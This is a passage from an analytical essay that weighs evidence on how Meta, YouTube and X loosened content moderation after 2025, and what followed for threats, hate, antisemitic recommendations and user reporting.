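The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tried to measure the effects of Meta's changes from outside the company in a report published on 9 June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. The comments came from the six months before and after the changes, and the researchers used AI models to find abuse in them.

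Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the totals used to calculate the last column of this table.

| Comments | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | ×4.2 | ×1.7 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | ×4.3 | ×1.7 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | ×2.5 | ×1.0 |
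| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | ×2.5 | |

If threats had grown only as fast as comments, there would have been about 4,600 after the change. About half of the increase therefore came from the greater number of comments, and half from a higher rate of threats. Harassment grew no faster than comments. CCDH attributes the extra comments to Facebook's decision to recommend more political posts. If that is right, the ranking caused much of the rise in abuse. A new president taking office could also have brought more people to these pages.

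The AI models' labels were about 79% accurate. If that means a fifth of the flagged comments were not abusive, and the proportion was the same in both periods, the true numbers are lower but the ratios still hold. A more serious weakness is that there is no comparison, such as comments about the same politicians on a platform that had not changed its policies. If CCDH collected all the comments at the same time, Meta also had more time to remove the older ones.

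*Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) counted only comments likely to break Meta's current policies. The increase is therefore in abuse that Meta still bans, which points to weaker enforcement rather than narrower rules. Insults that Meta's new rules allow would be in addition to the comments counted.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is also a campaign group and used these findings in a petition to Zuckerberg, so it had a reason to emphasise the fourfold increase over the smaller change in rates. Meta questioned the report's conclusions and pointed to its own stable figures for hate speech. The two sets of figures could both be accurate, because Meta's average covers everything people view on Facebook, and the comments below 100 politicians' posts are a tiny part of that.

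### New accounts on Instagram

In November 2026, the Nexus Project, which researches and campaigns against antisemitism, opened new Instagram accounts and recorded what the app recommended. On one account, which followed only Instagram's official account, the researchers searched for "synagogue" and watched some of the resulting videos. The first was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, antisemitic posts filled nearly the whole feed. When the researchers reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that the videos did not break its rules.

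Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, got similar search results on another account. A week later, she repeated the test on a new account for *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. She liked no posts and followed no accounts, and antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the feed within 20 minutes. She had tapped on hateful posts and looked through the accounts that shared them, though, much as the Nexus researchers had watched hateful videos.

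These tests show how quickly Instagram can fill a feed with such material once someone pays attention to it. They don't show how many ordinary users this happens to. Nobody ran the same test before January 2025, and Nexus's published summary includes no count of posts or accounts. A stronger test would use a hundred accounts, include searches for "cathedral" and "mosque" as well as "synagogue", and set a fixed rule for what to watch.

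Meta said the report contained inaccuracies and that it had not removed any protections specific to antisemitism. If those protections remained, the looser rules cannot explain these feeds. The more likely causes are weaker enforcement and a ranking system that responds to whatever people watch.

### YouTube and X

YouTube made a narrower change and did not announce it. By June 2025, it had told moderators to leave up videos of public interest, such as political debates, if no more than half of their content broke the rules, up from a quarter. YouTube said it wanted to protect free expression. A 20-minute discussion with eight minutes of prohibited claims would have been removed under the old threshold but now stays up, though the published rule against those claims is the same.

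X began relaxing its rules earlier and went further. Musk, who objected to what he called "woke" culture, cut the company's safety staff in 2022 and then relied on Community Notes. The platform stopped enforcing its policy on Covid-19 misinformation that November, and in April 2023 it dropped an explicit ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people.

Christopher reports that violent threats against candidates on X rose fivefold before the November 2026 midterms, citing a CCDH study of replies to ten candidates in close races. The increase is weak evidence about the effect of X's rule changes, because those changes were several years old by then and threats are likely to increase before any election.

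### Who does the work instead

Looser rules eliminate some work, since platforms don't have to review posts that are now allowed and users don't have to appeal their removal. Meta reported that both appeals and restored posts fell in early 2025.

Meta left other moderation work to users, who took on little of it. According to Ynetnews, Meta's automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the changes to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if Meta had acted on every extra report, they would have replaced less than 3% of the lost removals. Some of the lost removals would have been mistakes, but by Meta's own estimate no more than about a fifth.

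Reporting a post may also achieve little. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram that it considered in breach of the rules, including some linked to terrorist groups. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or 7.5% of the total, and in 20 cases said it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Israel National News. The ADL is a campaign group and chose the examples itself, so this removal rate can't be taken as typical. The 20 replies about capacity are stronger evidence because they came from Instagram.

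Volunteers now write the corrections that Meta used to pay fact-checkers for, and these notes appear only after enough people have rated them. If Facebook posts still gain engagement as quickly as they did in 2020, they will have received about 80% of their engagement by the time a note appears after 21 hours.

Meta has kept stricter standards for advertisements. Its report on disinfocode.eu, a site for companies that have signed the EU's disinformation code, says it bans ads containing claims that fact-checkers have rated false. Ads may still appear next to posts that Meta would once have removed. In April 2026 the ADL, a critic of Meta, predicted that this could cost the company revenue, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*.

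Public officials now do some of the work of checking on Meta. Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) describes 18 lawmakers pressing Zuckerberg about deceptive political posts before the midterms. Such a letter takes far less effort than moderating the posts, but it doesn't remove any of them.

### A new limit

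Zuckerberg claimed that content gets more engagement the closer it comes to the limit of what a platform allows, wherever that limit is drawn. If he is right, relaxing a rule won't end the problem, because creators will compete to get close to the new limit. But the claim could be true for two reasons, which have different consequences.

People may be drawn to extreme posts because they are extreme or because they seem forbidden. In the first case, a looser rule adds the most engaging posts yet to the feed, and the ranking system will spread them. In the second, an insult may lose some of its appeal once it is allowed. Meta could find out which by comparing engagement with the same kinds of insult before and after January 2025.

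Some outside evidence fits the first explanation. Lempkowicz (2026), in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*, reports on a study of Instagram accounts that post short clips. Only 92 of the 1,960 sampled videos were antisemitic, but they were nearly seven times as likely as the others to be among an account's most viewed. The study comes from another campaign group and has no figures from before the rules changed.

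Creators still seem to be working around a limit. The Nexus Project describes videos that stay vague and leave commenters to supply the antisemitism, and others that use number codes for conspiracy theories. Codes can also help like-minded people recognise each other, but creators would have less use for them if they could post anything.

A looser rule can be harder to apply than the one it replaces. In March 2026 Meta said it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, only when they also contained signs of a threat. A moderator enforcing a complete ban only has to recognise the movement's slogans, but one enforcing the new rule also has to decide whether "the storm is coming" is a threat or a prediction.
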